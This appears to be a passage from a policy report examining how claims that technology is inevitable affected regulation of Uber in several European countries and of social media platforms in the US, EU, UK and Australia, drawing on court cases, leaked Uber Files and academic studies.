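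Uber used the other two tactics, delaying new rules and taking time to comply with them, once the government tried to change the law. In September 2017, three years after Uber's arrival, the infrastructure ministry proposed a strict bill. It defined intermediaries so broadly that Uber could no longer avoid regulation by calling itself something else, and it added penalties, including blocking the app. It also let cities keep an exam on the law and local geography. Many Uber drivers were recent immigrants who relied on satellite navigation and would have struggled to pass.

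Uber replied in a letter dated 18 October 2017. It agreed that Poland needed new rules and asked for more discussion of them. But it advised the government not to hurry, because technology was changing so fast that "restrictive and rigid rules could very quickly again become obsolete". It also claimed to have more than a million Polish users and cited research finding that 70% of young people in Poland couldn't imagine life without mobile apps.

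Of all the evidence on ride-hailing, this letter comes closest to a claim of inevitability made to postpone a law. Uber argued cautiously, saying that technology "could" soon make any strict rules Poland adopted obsolete and accepting regulation in principle. But a rule that becomes obsolete can still have been useful before then. Uber's point was fair for the geography exam, because satellite navigation does much of what the exam tested, but weaker for penalties for breaking the law, which don't depend on any particular technology.

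Two deputy prime ministers also opposed the bill. Mateusz Morawiecki, who was also finance minister, called the sharing economy a "trend of the future" and argued that Uber raised productivity in a country short of workers. Jarosław Gowin compared the infrastructure ministry to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution. The comparison implies that resisting the technology is hopeless as well as foolish. Gowin also withheld support from a smaller measure that would have given labour inspectors better tools to enforce the existing law.

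Uber probably didn't have to persuade Gowin of much. As justice minister in 2012, before the company came to Poland, he had tried to deregulate the taxi trade completely but failed after drivers protested. By blocking new rules for Uber, he got much of what he had wanted then without another fight with the drivers. He was also describing digital platforms as part of a "fourth industrial revolution" in 2016, a year before the letter. Talk of the future may have helped him defend a position he already held.

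The infrastructure ministry published a new proposal in October 2018. A week later the American ambassador, Georgette Mosbacher, warned the minister that it would harm investment and relations between Poland and the United States, adding by hand, "please don't make such a far reaching mistake". Parliament passed a weaker law in April 2019, which the press called "lex Uber". It required drivers to have a licence and intermediaries to register and work only with licensed drivers, but it also accommodated Uber by dropping the exam in big cities and letting drivers use an app in place of a taximeter. Uber and several other organisations asked for more time before the law took effect, and the government extended the period from 30 days to 90.

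Uber then missed the April 2020 deadline for registering as an intermediary. That January it had given drivers new contracts stating that it was neither a transport provider nor a transport agent, which contradicted the new law. Emergency Covid-19 legislation moved the deadline to 30 September 2020, when the company complied.

In late 2016 Uber claimed that 350,000 people in Poland had used the app at least once. By 2021 it claimed 4.5 million, including 60% of the people living in the cities it served. These are the company's own numbers, and they may include people who rode only once. Even so, a politician proposing the strict bill in 2021 would have faced a far larger business than the ministry had in 2017.

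Mazur and Serafin call stalling a contributing cause of Uber's power in Poland, perhaps a necessary one, but not sufficient by itself. Uber also needed cheap fares, advertising and an app that people liked to gain customers. They add that platforms can sometimes rely on officials who are "more than happy" to see the state slowed down, since inaction gives voters cheap rides without a public battle over deregulation. Uber had such help in Poland, but they think stalling may also work without it.

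### Germany stops the low-cost service

Uber started in Berlin in January 2013 with luxury cars, which caused no legal trouble. When it added UberPop in April 2014, local taxi companies immediately went to court. It expanded to Hamburg in July, and an injunction followed within days. Taxi Deutschland, a national taxi-hailing service, then sued for a nationwide ban, alleging unfair competition, and a court granted an injunction in September. Taxi companies ran undercover operations to catch UberPop drivers, who faced heavy fines. A Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015, less than a year after the service began.

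Before Uber, the German taxi market looked much like the American one. Cities limited the number of taxis, and the existing firms were powerful. Thelen explains the different result mainly by how the German firms were organised. They belonged to national associations that could oppose Uber across the whole country, whereas in the United States Uber could take on cities one at a time and play them off against each other. The German firms' lawsuits also turned the dispute into a technical legal question for the courts, where the app's popularity mattered much less.

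Speed was important because a ride-hailing service depends on a cycle. More drivers mean shorter waits and lower prices, which attract passengers, who attract more drivers. In Germany the early legal action made drivers hard to recruit, so the cycle never started. Even in Munich passengers faced long waits. Politicians therefore risked offending few loyal users when they had to take a position.

Thelen's survey of the press supports this account, in which the German taxi industry made the dispute national from the start, though newspaper coverage is an imperfect measure of influence. The taxi industry appears in 58% of her 184 German articles and city governments in only 11%. In her American articles, city governments appear most often, and the taxi industry is second at 23%. The German press also tended to describe Uber as the Goliath, backed by rich investors, while American papers more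 often wrote about taxis as a monopoly.

Some Germans argued that the country's rules were out of date. The Monopolies Commission, an independent board that advises the government on competition, warned against "overregulation" and the defence of outdated business models. The head of the federal cartel office welcomed Uber's arrival and suggested that the taxi market might need some reform. But the transport and labour ministers, from different parties, both strongly criticised the company. Taxi firms didn't have to wait for these officials to agree, because they could ask a court to apply an existing licensing law.

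According to Drapalova and Wegrich (2024), in *Platforms´ regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe*, Germany later replaced its ban with a new framework that legalised ride-hailing but imposed obligations, such as a duty to return to headquarters after dropping off a passenger. This duty makes it harder for drivers to go straight from one customer to the next, as taxis do. By refusing ride-hailing at first, Germany kept the power to set the conditions for allowing it.

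### Sweden and Denmark worry about tax

Sweden abolished limits on the number of taxis in 1990 and let firms compete on price, so Uber faced no taxi monopoly there. Most taxis worked under brands that set fares and passed on bookings but owned no cars, which is roughly what Uber did. A senior civil servant told Thelen that, officially, "Uber is just another operator". Uber's drivers still needed a commercial licence, special number plates and a taximeter.

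Sweden's tax authorities couldn't see what Uber drivers earned. Under the old system, taxi companies employed most drivers and withheld their taxes, and taximeters recorded the fares. Uber's passengers paid through the app, and the money went to the company's European headquarters in the Netherlands, which sent 80% of it to the driver. The Swedish tax agency had no record of these payments. Cars still had taximeters, but drivers typically set them to a fixed 90 kronor regardless of the trip's length.

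This brought the unions in for a different reason than in the United States. Most Swedish social benefits depend on tax revenue rather than on having an employer. A representative of the taxi drivers' union told Thelen that "Uber is here to stay" and that the big issue was who would pay the taxes. The first statement is an inevitability claim, but the representative still treated the tax question as open. Taxi firms, unions and tax officials could all appeal to Swedes as taxpayers, which made it harder for Uber to present the dispute as one between consumers and a selfish industry.

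Undercover operations exposed tax evasion, and courts convicted 21 Uber drivers. UberPop ended in May 2016, while the service with licensed drivers continued. The government passed a stopgap law requiring all drivers to report their taximeter data regularly, and appointed a commission to find a longer-term solution. The commission proposed replacing the compulsory taximeter with equipment that could take data from an app and send it to the authorities. By late 2018 the government was planning a law to create a category of taxi that used such equipment. The taximeter was outdated for Uber's purposes, and Sweden chose to replace the device and keep collecting the tax. The Polish government could have responded to Uber's letter in a similar way.

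In Denmark, too, Thelen finds that tax dominated the debate. Internal records show that the company used a fake version of its app on suspected Danish officials to evade enforcement, as it did in Portland. According to ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, staff also discussed "blackout geofences" around Danish police stations, within which the app wouldn't work properly unless an employee had cleared the user. Drapalova and Wegrich found Nordic cities rigorously enforcing existing law in 2019. They think this was probably because the region emphasized tax compliance and had deregulated taxis early, which left fewer restrictions for a newcomer to break.

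### The Dutch taxi law

Dutch officials heard an argument very like the one in the Polish letter about three years earlier. Uber launched UberPop in Amsterdam in July 2014. The Netherlands had opened its taxi market to new drivers in 2000 but still required a permit, a clean criminal record, a car with blue number plates and an on-board computer that tracked routes and driving hours. The transport ministry and the city called UberPop illegal from the first day, and a court agreed in December. Inspectors fined drivers, and Uber paid the fines. In March 2015 the authorities raided the company's Amsterdam headquarters.

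Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019), in *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy*, studied the sixteen months before Uber withdrew the service in November 2015. They read 322 newspaper articles and interviewed officials, taxi representatives, journalists and Wilma Mansveld, the secretary of state then responsible for taxis. Uber did not give an interview, so their account of the company's reasoning relies on its public statements.

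Uber's Dutch director, Niek van Leeuwen, said repeatedly that the law was outdated. He pointed out that it dated from 2000, before Google had a Dutch page and before Facebook or the iPhone existed. He also said that "regulation follows innovation", which Pelzer and colleagues read as suggesting that this was the natural course of events. In January 2015 the top civil servant at the economic affairs ministry also used Uber as an example in a speech about the need for regulation to keep up with technology. In May, when Mansveld announced a revision of the taxi law, her ministry presented most of the changes as a response to innovation.

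But the revision left UberPop illegal. It dropped the requirements for a taximeter and a printed receipt, but kept those for blue plates and an on-board computer. The ministry wanted licensing to protect passengers and the computer to help enforce tax and labour law. Officials had agreed with Uber that technology makes rules outdated, and then reviewed the rules to decide which ones it had affected.

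Uber had lobbied hard against this result. It gave members of parliament a breakfast presentation, sent the transport ministry a legal template from the United States and gathered more than 16,000 signatures on a petition. Its main success was a parliamentary vote to let cities hold experiments exempt from the normal rules, but by February 2019 no city had used the option for UberPop.

Pelzer and colleagues think the company's conduct was partly to blame. It kept the illegal service running while asking for the law to change, and the ministry refused to treat it as a partner in writing new rules. They suggest that Uber might have done better by suspending UberPop after it lost in court. The government also had less principled reasons to stand firm. It had spent large subsidies on the on-board computers, and dropping them would have been embarrassing after a series of failed public IT projects.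 Licensed taxi drivers had begun attacking UberPop drivers, which recalled earlier taxi riots in Amsterdam. The licensed drivers also liked the computer because it kept competitors out. The old system had become entrenched too, and here that helped the government hold its position.

### What Uber said in private

The internal records that describe Uber's conduct in Denmark come from the Uber Files, a leak of 124,000 emails, text messages, presentations and other documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, who had led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave the files to the Guardian, which shared them with ICIJ and other news organisations. They are unusually valuable for studying inevitability claims because they let researchers compare what the company told governments with what its staff told one another.

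Before Uber launched in Poland in 2014, a consultant asked MacGann for guidance. He replied that there were no case studies as such, because "basically Uber launches" and a regulatory and legal storm follows. While governments were trying to shut the service down in Thailand and India, Uber's head of global communications told a colleague that the company was "just fucking illegal". Fortune (2022) reported that MacGann later told a conference that "we all knew we were breaking the rules" and that some colleagues had told others not to worry about a bad law.

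These people thought the rules were wrong, and some thought they could get away with breaking them, but they still believed the rules had force. The company used a "kill switch" to cut its computers off from its servers during official raids in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Hungary, Romania and India. A lawyer circulated instructions for staff on what to do if police arrived. The company's proposed worldwide budget for lobbying and related work in 2016 was $90 million.

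Uber mostly told governments that it was helping to create a better future. At Davos in 2016, Travis Kalanick told Joe Biden, then the American vice-president, that the company was changing cities and work for the better. Biden was impressed enough to alter a speech he gave later that day. ICIJ found that claims about transforming the workforce were central to Uber's pitch in every market. Such claims can make regulators feel that opposition is old-fashioned, but they promise benefits more than they deny that governments have a choice.

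ICIJ's *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament* reports MacGann's October 2022 testimony that Uber had offered to stop UberPop if politicians changed the law as it wanted, and had used drivers and customers against officials who resisted. He called the Dutch experience "quite surreal" because one part of the state was enforcing the law against Uber while another welcomed it. According to the files, Neelie Kroes, a former Dutch minister and European commissioner, pressed members of the Dutch government to make the regulator and police back off. Kroes says she had no formal or informal role at Uber at the time.

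The leak covers only Uber's most aggressive years, and it comes from one participant who regrets his part in them. Uber says it changed completely in 2017 under a new chief executive and makes no excuses for its earlier conduct. Kalanick's spokeswoman denied that he had authorised any obstruction of justice and questioned whether the documents were authentic.

The files also don't prove that talk about the future was insincere. The University of Edinburgh's *Governments are lagging behind digital entrepreneurs*, a comment on the leak, observes that founders are mostly convinced they are on the right side of history and that the law is backward-looking. An executive can believe this and still fear a police raid or a ban. A company that is spending investors' money on cheap fares might not survive a ban of two or three years, even if it would have won in the end.

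### Enforcement since 2017 and the platform work directive

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Uber's argument that it was only a technology firm and ruled that it was a transport company, so national and local transport rules could apply to it. Drapalova and Wegrich credit the ruling with prompting several lenient countries, including Bulgaria and Slovakia, to regulate in 2018 and 2019.

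Their study compares 99 European cities in 2019 and 2022. In 2019, about 30% of the cities applied existing rules to Uber or banned it. By 2022, 61% were applying existing rules. Over the same period, the share responding with new rules fell from about half to 15%. Some of this shift may come from cities enforcing rules they had recently written, and the study doesn't record whether new rules were looser or tighter than the old ones. Still, the shift is hard to reconcile with any theory that platforms only get harder to restrict as they grow. Uber was present in 66 of the cities in 2019 and 64 in 2022, so stricter enforcement seldom drove it out.

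The EU has also addressed whether drivers are employees, a question American courts and legislatures have mostly answered in the companies' favour. Its platform work directive passed in October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiation. Only Germany abstained, because of a split in its governing coalition, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a commentator's blog. A directive sets requirements that each member country must then write into its own law. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains that, under this one, the law presumes a worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers gain the right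 to contest automated decisions about their working conditions and to have a human review significant ones.

Uber's director of EU public policy told the European Parliament in 2022 that the company welcomed the draft, but that most drivers didn't want to be employees. This argument was about drivers' preferences and left open whether a government could make them employees.

Member countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four missed the deadline and that unions warn some of the others plan to weaken existing labour law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Poland, Germany, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands are therefore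 all late. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that three countries had laws the day before the deadline and about half of the remaining 24 were debating bills. Being a few days late is weak evidence of resistance. But Germany, which stopped UberPop faster than its neighbours, is not ahead of them on employment status, where competitors have no existing licensing rule to enforce.

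### Use, uptake and timing

In Europe, Uber made mild claims about the future. In Poland and the Netherlands, it argued that technology was outpacing the rules. This was a reason to rewrite the rules, but the new ones could still be strict. In the Polish letter, Uber also predicted that strict new rules would soon be outdated, and gave this as a reason not to hurry. Most of its other arguments were about jobs, prices, traffic and consumer choice.

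Officials in Poland and the Netherlands spoke in similar terms. The evidence that officials adopted the idea of inevitability is stronger in Poland, where two deputy prime ministers used such language while opposing a particular bill. The Dutch civil servant made a general case for modern regulation, which is compatible with acting at once. The Polish sympathisers also had more power, since they were senior enough to delay the infrastructure ministry's bill. In the Netherlands the economic affairs ministry was sympathetic to Uber, but the transport ministry controlled the taxi law and its enforcement.

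The same difference may explain why stalling worked in one country and not the other. Mazur and Serafin call for research on places where the tactics failed, and the Netherlands looks like one. Uber disputed its classification there, paid drivers' fines, showed officials a fake app and cut off its computers during a raid. It still lost UberPop in sixteen months. The ministry wanted to enforce the law, and a court ruled within six months.

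Constraining rules clearly came late in Poland. Germany had a nationwide injunction five months after UberPop's launch, and Hungary had already passed a law similar to the Polish bill of 2017. The claim of inevitability can explain only part of the delay. The ministry proposed nothing during Uber's first three years in Poland, while the company disputed its classification, tied up inspectors and prolonged trials. None of these delays depended on officials believing the claim. The letter and the ministers' speeches could have mattered in the next nineteen months, between the strict bill and the weaker law of April 2019, as could the American ambassador's warning and Gowin's older wish to open up the taxi trade. The law's transition periods and Uber's failure to register on time took up the last seventeen months, nearly six of which were covered by the pandemic extension.

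## Social media: two decades of light US rules, and what other countries did

Uber had to evade or change licensing laws almost everywhere it went, but US law already favored social media companies when they started. In 1996, eight years before Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook, Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. By 1997 the White House was telling federal agencies to let online businesses regulate themselves.

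### Immunity before the platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in February 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person wrote. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. Its sponsors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, were reacting to a New York court's 1995 decision about Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive posts, and the court held that this made it responsible, like a newspaper, for a libel a user had posted. A company that never looked at its boards would have been safer, so the decision discouraged the moderation Congress wanted.

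In the same Act, Congress made it a crime to send indecent material to children online, so it evidently thought it could control the internet. The Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997 because it restricted too much lawful speech between adults. Section 230, which protects companies that host other people's content, survived.

The argument that regulation was futile came from the executive branch. In July 1997 the Clinton White House issued a framework for electronic commerce, which called on governments to let the private sector lead and encourage self-regulation. It argued that business models had to change as fast as the technology, so attempts to regulate them were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if the rules were specific to one technology. It therefore urged governments not to impose new and unnecessary regulations. Clinton's accompanying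 directive, printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), told the heads of federal agencies to follow these principles.

Uber made almost the same argument in its letter to the Polish government twenty years later. But in 1997, before any of today's big platforms existed, a government was making it about its own laws, as a reason to hold back from regulating.

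The administration didn't apply the argument to everything. It wanted strong copyright treaties for the internet, because sellers needed to know that nobody would steal their work. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protects websites from copyright claims only if they take down infringing material when the owner complains. The administration also wanted a worldwide ban on internet tariffs quickly, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs", but it worried about such entrenchment only with taxes. It did accept that self-regulation of electronic payments might eventually not be enough.

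Officials may have picked up this way of thinking from earlier internet enthusiasts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* cites the historian Fred Turner, who traced a libertarian and utopian picture of the internet from the counterculture of the 1960s to the Congress of the 1990s. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist, wrote the best-known manifesto for this view in February 1996 to protest against the Act that contained both Section 230 and the indecency ban. Barlow was a campaigner, not a company executive. He told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". This proved wrong within a few years, when US courts enforced copyright law against Napster.

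Congress passed Section 230 before Facebook existed, so nothing the company's executives said could have caused that decision. Their rhetoric could have prolonged the delay by discouraging legislators from revisiting a law written for message boards. Congress did revisit it in 2018, though, when it removed the immunity of sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. Section 230 also explains only part of what followed. It concerns liability for other people's posts and never prevented Congress from limiting the data that companies collect. In 1998 Congress limited the collection of data from children under 13 by requiring a parent's consent. Section 230 therefore doesn't explain why there is no similar law for everyone else.

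### What the executives said

The most famous claim from a social media executive is about privacy. In December 2009 Facebook made more of what people posted public by default. *Facebook CEO* (Prince, 2010) reported that Zuckerberg defended the change a month later at the Crunchies, a technology awards ceremony in San Francisco. He said that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people. Dark Reading quotes him as saying "that social norm is just something that has evolved over time", and he described Facebook's role as keeping its system up to date with that norm.

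Many people remember Mark Zuckerberg declaring that the age of privacy was over. Carpenter (2010), in *Facebook’s Mark Zuckerberg*, couldn't find those words in the recording, but did find him saying, "We decided that these would be social norms now", which seems inconsistent with the idea that the norms had evolved by themselves. Carpenter, a political scientist, argues that the way to test whether a norm exists is to see whether people react badly when someone breaks it. The uproar over Facebook's new settings suggested to her that the old norm still existed.

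Zuckerberg was describing norms he said people had already adopted, not talking about laws or predicting that they would fail. His remark also didn't match Facebook's earlier announcement, which, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Is Privacy on Facebook So Last Decade?*, presented the same changes as a way to give users "even greater control" over their information. If officials heard the remark, it didn't stop them from acting. In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving its users, partly through the December 2009 changes. Facebook settled by accepting twenty years of outside privacy audits.

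In a 2016 internal memo, Facebook vice-president Andrew Bosworth argued that the company's growth had not been inevitable. He wrote that "the natural state of the world is not connected" and that Facebook would be less than half its size without aggressive growth tactics. He later said that he had meant to provoke discussion and hadn't agreed with the memo even when he wrote it. Still, he probably would not have written it if Facebook's managers had taken their success for granted.

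When executives were questioned about harm, they usually argued that the benefits were larger. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, compared social media to cars, which kill people but, in his view, create far more value than they destroy. In *The Myth of Tech Exceptionalism*, Eisenstat, who ran Facebook's election-integrity work on political advertising in 2018, and Gilman point out that cars are among the most heavily regulated products in America and Europe. They also describe an industry belief that regulators apply rules to systems that technology will soon replace anyway. This is much closer to an inevitability claim, but they say that people in the industry rarely state the underlying myth plainly, which makes it difficult to show that any official heard it.

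### Zuboff and "inevitabilism"

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has made the best-known case that talk of inevitability helped these companies escape control. She uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean the business of collecting data about people's behaviour to predict and influence it, and "inevitabilism" to mean the doctrine that this business had to arise. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she says that the companies sold their practices as an unavoidable consequence of digital technology, and that people in the West conclude they must live with those practices because they think it wrong to impede technological progress. Zuboff calls this a category error, because surveillance capitalism depends on digital technology, which can exist without it.

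Her example is Google, which owns YouTube. In 2009 the public learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, explained that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff (2019), in *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?*, replies that search engines don't have to retain anything and that Schmidt was presenting a commercial choice as a technical necessity. Google did have a technical reason to keep search logs, since by Zuboff's own account it used them to improve its results, but that wouldn't explain keeping them indefinitely.

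Zuboff also interviewed several dozen data scientists for her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In a passage quoted in *Brave New (Digital) World* (Nedzhvetskaya, 2019), she reports that nearly all of them regarded inevitability rhetoric as "a Trojan horse for powerful economic imperatives". If so, people in the industry often heard such rhetoric and distrusted it. The Trojan horse image may be Zuboff's own, since she uses it elsewhere in her own voice. The data scientists' views also don't show what persuaded Congress.

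Her book lists inevitabilism as only one of sixteen reasons why the companies "got away with it". Others include a political consensus in favour of self-regulation and people's growing dependence on the services. Her article emphasizes two conditions, this dependence and the fact that the companies no longer need the public as customers or employees in the way that Ford did.

Another of her reasons is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had been discussing privacy bills that might have outlawed some of the practices Google came to rely on, but after the attacks the government became much more interested in surveillance. The timing gives her some support. In May 2000 the FTC recommended, by three votes to two, that Congress legislate on online privacy because self-regulation hadn't achieved enough. In October 2001 a new chairman dropped the recommendation and promised to enforce existing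 law more vigorously. The change of leadership may have mattered as much as the attacks. Either way, the recommendation in 2000 counts against the theory that belief in inevitability kept officials passive, because they had tried self-regulation for three years and a majority had concluded that it wasn't working.

Some critics think Zuboff replaces one kind of determinism with another. DiBella (2019) notes that she rejects inevitabilism but tells a history driven by ideology, and fears that her portrait of the companies will paralyse readers. He would have liked more about successful resistance, such as San Francisco's ban on the city's use of facial recognition. In *New Left Review*, Lucas argues that she exaggerates the companies' power. They earn almost all their revenue from advertising, so other businesses' profits limit what they can make. They also could not guarantee sales to every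 advertiser, because customers who spend more on one product have less to spend on others. He also doubts that anyone can separate the data Google uses to improve its searches from the data it uses to sell advertisements, since they may be the same.

Lucas explains the timing of political concern differently. He says that Barack Obama's campaigns used personal data to target voters without much objection, and that the establishment became alarmed only when Donald Trump's campaign and the Brexit campaign did the same in 2016. This may describe American politics fairly well, but it fits the European data law he lists among the results less well, because the EU adopted that law in April 2016, before either vote.

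### Privacy as individual control

The industry's main argument to Congress about privacy was that people should control their own information. In a 2021 book quoted by *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, the law professor Ari Waldman examined more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. He found that technology executives defined privacy as individual choice and control "every time". He thinks this definition is so narrow that companies can honestly say they care about privacy while doing little to protect it.

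The promise of user control is a different argument from inevitability, and in one respect the opposite, because it tells people they already have a choice, whereas an executive who says privacy is disappearing tells them they have none. But it can also delay rules that would constrain companies. If privacy means choosing what to disclose, then a company that publishes a policy and offers some settings has largely met its obligations, and a law that bans certain kinds of data collection even when users agree to them starts to look paternalistic. According to AdExchanger, the online advertising industry promoted a version of this idea, called "notice and choice", for well over a decade.

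The idea was persuasive partly because many people outside the industry shared it. Zuboff herself defines privacy by the right to decide whether to disclose something, and quotes a Supreme Court justice who wrote something similar in 1967. She objects that companies took the decision away from people, while Waldman argues that individual decisions were never going to be enough.

Waldman offers some evidence that officials adopted the industry's view, since FTC reports often deferred to industry practices as a way to meet the commission's standards. He doesn't show that Congress would have passed a stricter law if executives had argued differently. But the hearings are good evidence of what companies chose to argue to legislators, and he didn't find the companies arguing that regulation was futile.

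### After Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of them had never taken the quiz, but the app also collected information about participants' friends. Culpepper, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, treats the scandal as an example of how platform power breaks down. It showed users that Facebook's interests could conflict with theirs and changed how they understood the value of personal data.

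Congress summoned Zuckerberg the next month. He told a House committee that it was "inevitable that there will need to be some regulation", but that legislators should choose the rules carefully. A year later he published an article asking for new laws on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services.

California acted first, passing the California Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018. The legislature took about a week, so that a property developer would withdraw a stricter ballot measure he had funded. The law gave people the right to see the data a company held on them, delete it and stop its sale. In September the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on consumer privacy with witnesses from AT&T, Apple, Amazon, Charter, Google and Twitter. All six supported a federal law that would preempt California's, according to EFF (2018), the digital-rights group that Barlow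 had helped found. No witness represented consumers, and the committee's chairman, John Thune, acknowledged the "angst" this had caused and promised more varied panels. He also told the executives that people might look back on the year as a "watershed" for data privacy, Compliance Week reported.

In Congress, a bipartisan privacy bill got further in 2022 than any predecessor, but it stalled before a full House vote after Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would override state laws. A successor failed in the summer of 2024, "seemingly squashed", as Miller (2024) put it in *Transcript*, days before another Senate hearing on the need to protect Americans' privacy. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, counted 13 data privacy hearings by one House committee in the 2023–24 Congress. When the committee then asked the public for further views, the think tank replied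 that most experts' positions were already well known.

This resembles the stalling in Poland, but it took less effort from the companies. Uber had to prolong trials and occupy inspectors because Poland already had a law to enforce. The US had no general federal privacy law, and a bill dies if nobody brings it to a vote. Companies were not responsible for every setback. Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, was defending California's strong privacy law, which the industry wanted to weaken. But the industry's demand for preemption still shaped the outcome, because legislators had to choose between a national law and California's.

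The executive branch went further under existing law. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, a record for a privacy case, for breaking its earlier settlement. The company could still collect most of the same data, as long as it described its practices honestly and followed stricter internal procedures.

### What other countries did

Other governments adopted broader rules for the same companies, at very different speeds.

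| Law | First formal proposal | Adopted | Applied to large platforms | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | April 2019 | October 2023 | March 2025, with most duties to children from July 2025 | 10% of worldwide revenue |
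| Australian minimum age of 16 | September 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 | A$49.5 million |

The GDPR requires a company to have a lawful reason, such as real consent, for each use it makes of personal data. It replaced a weaker directive from 1995, so Europe already had data protection authorities when Facebook arrived. American companies lobbied hard against the new law, and members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments to it. In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by American intelligence agencies. Culpepper argues that the leak broke the alliance between platforms and their users, because companies that people had seen as liberators now looked like "government spooks". In March 2014 the Parliament backed the law by 621 votes to 10.

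The EU proposed the law seventeen months before Snowden's leak, so the leak can't explain the proposal. It more likely made the law difficult to weaken. That effect also depended on timing, because the leak embarrassed the companies while a detailed bill was waiting for a vote. The Cambridge Analytica scandal embarrassed Facebook at least as much in 2018, but Congress had no comparable bill ready.

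Enforcement of the GDPR was slow. On the day it took effect, campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator oversees both platforms because their parent company, Meta, has its European headquarters in Dublin. It fined Meta €390 million over the practice in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints. Even so, the law changes what Meta does. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* notes that in 2024 the company let only people living in the EU refuse to have their data used to train its AI model.

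The Digital Services Act deals with content, the subject of Section 230. In 2000 the EU had given websites immunity on condition that they removed illegal material once they knew about it. The new Act keeps this immunity but makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, open some data to researchers and stop using children's personal data to target advertisements at them. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about who had been verified. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. American officials had put similar pressure on Poland over its Uber law.

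Britain took longer to act than the table suggests, because many people had been demanding action since the suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017. The government published its plans in 2019, and turning them into law took four and a half years under four prime ministers. The main dispute was over whether platforms should have to deal with material that is legal but harmful to adults, a requirement ministers eventually dropped. When age checks for pornography and other harmful material began in July 2025, many people downloaded software that hides their location. That October the regulator, Ofcom, imposed its first fine under the Act, of £20,000, on the message board 4chan, which refused to pay.

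Australia acted by far the fastest. Parliament passed its ban on social media accounts for under-16s about a week after the government introduced the bill, and gave the public a single day to comment. Meta asked legislators to wait for the results of a government trial of age-checking technology. They didn't, but they gave the platforms a year to prepare. By mid-January 2026, about five weeks after the ban began, platforms had removed or restricted roughly 4.7 million accounts. That figure is a poor measure of how many children have stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and some have surely opened new ones with a false age. But it shows that the companies could apply a rule many critics had called unworkable, at least to the accounts they could identify.

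Australia adopted one of the strictest rules in the world, a ban on social media accounts for children, when the platforms were about twenty years old and almost everyone used them. This is hard to explain with any simple theory that widely used technologies become too entrenched to regulate. The ban avoided the usual political danger of taking a service away from voters, because the people who lost it were too young to vote and many of their parents welcomed the help.

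### The United States in 2026

Congress has come closest to constraining platforms with a bill on children's safety, the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators first introduced in 2022. It would create a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from particular harms when they design their products. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Some Republican leaders there feared it would lead to censorship.

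At the end of June 2026 the House passed its own kids' online safety package by 267 votes to 117. The package left out the duty of care (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026), and Roll Call identified the competing Senate measure as its main obstacle (*Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It was one of four bills the committee advanced, and several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Supporters of the two versions disagree about how strict the rules should be, and both assume that strictness would make a difference.

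Richard Blumenthal, one of the Senate bill's original sponsors, treated the advance of AI as unstoppable in the hearings described earlier. An official can evidently believe that one technology is unstoppable and still spend years trying to constrain another.

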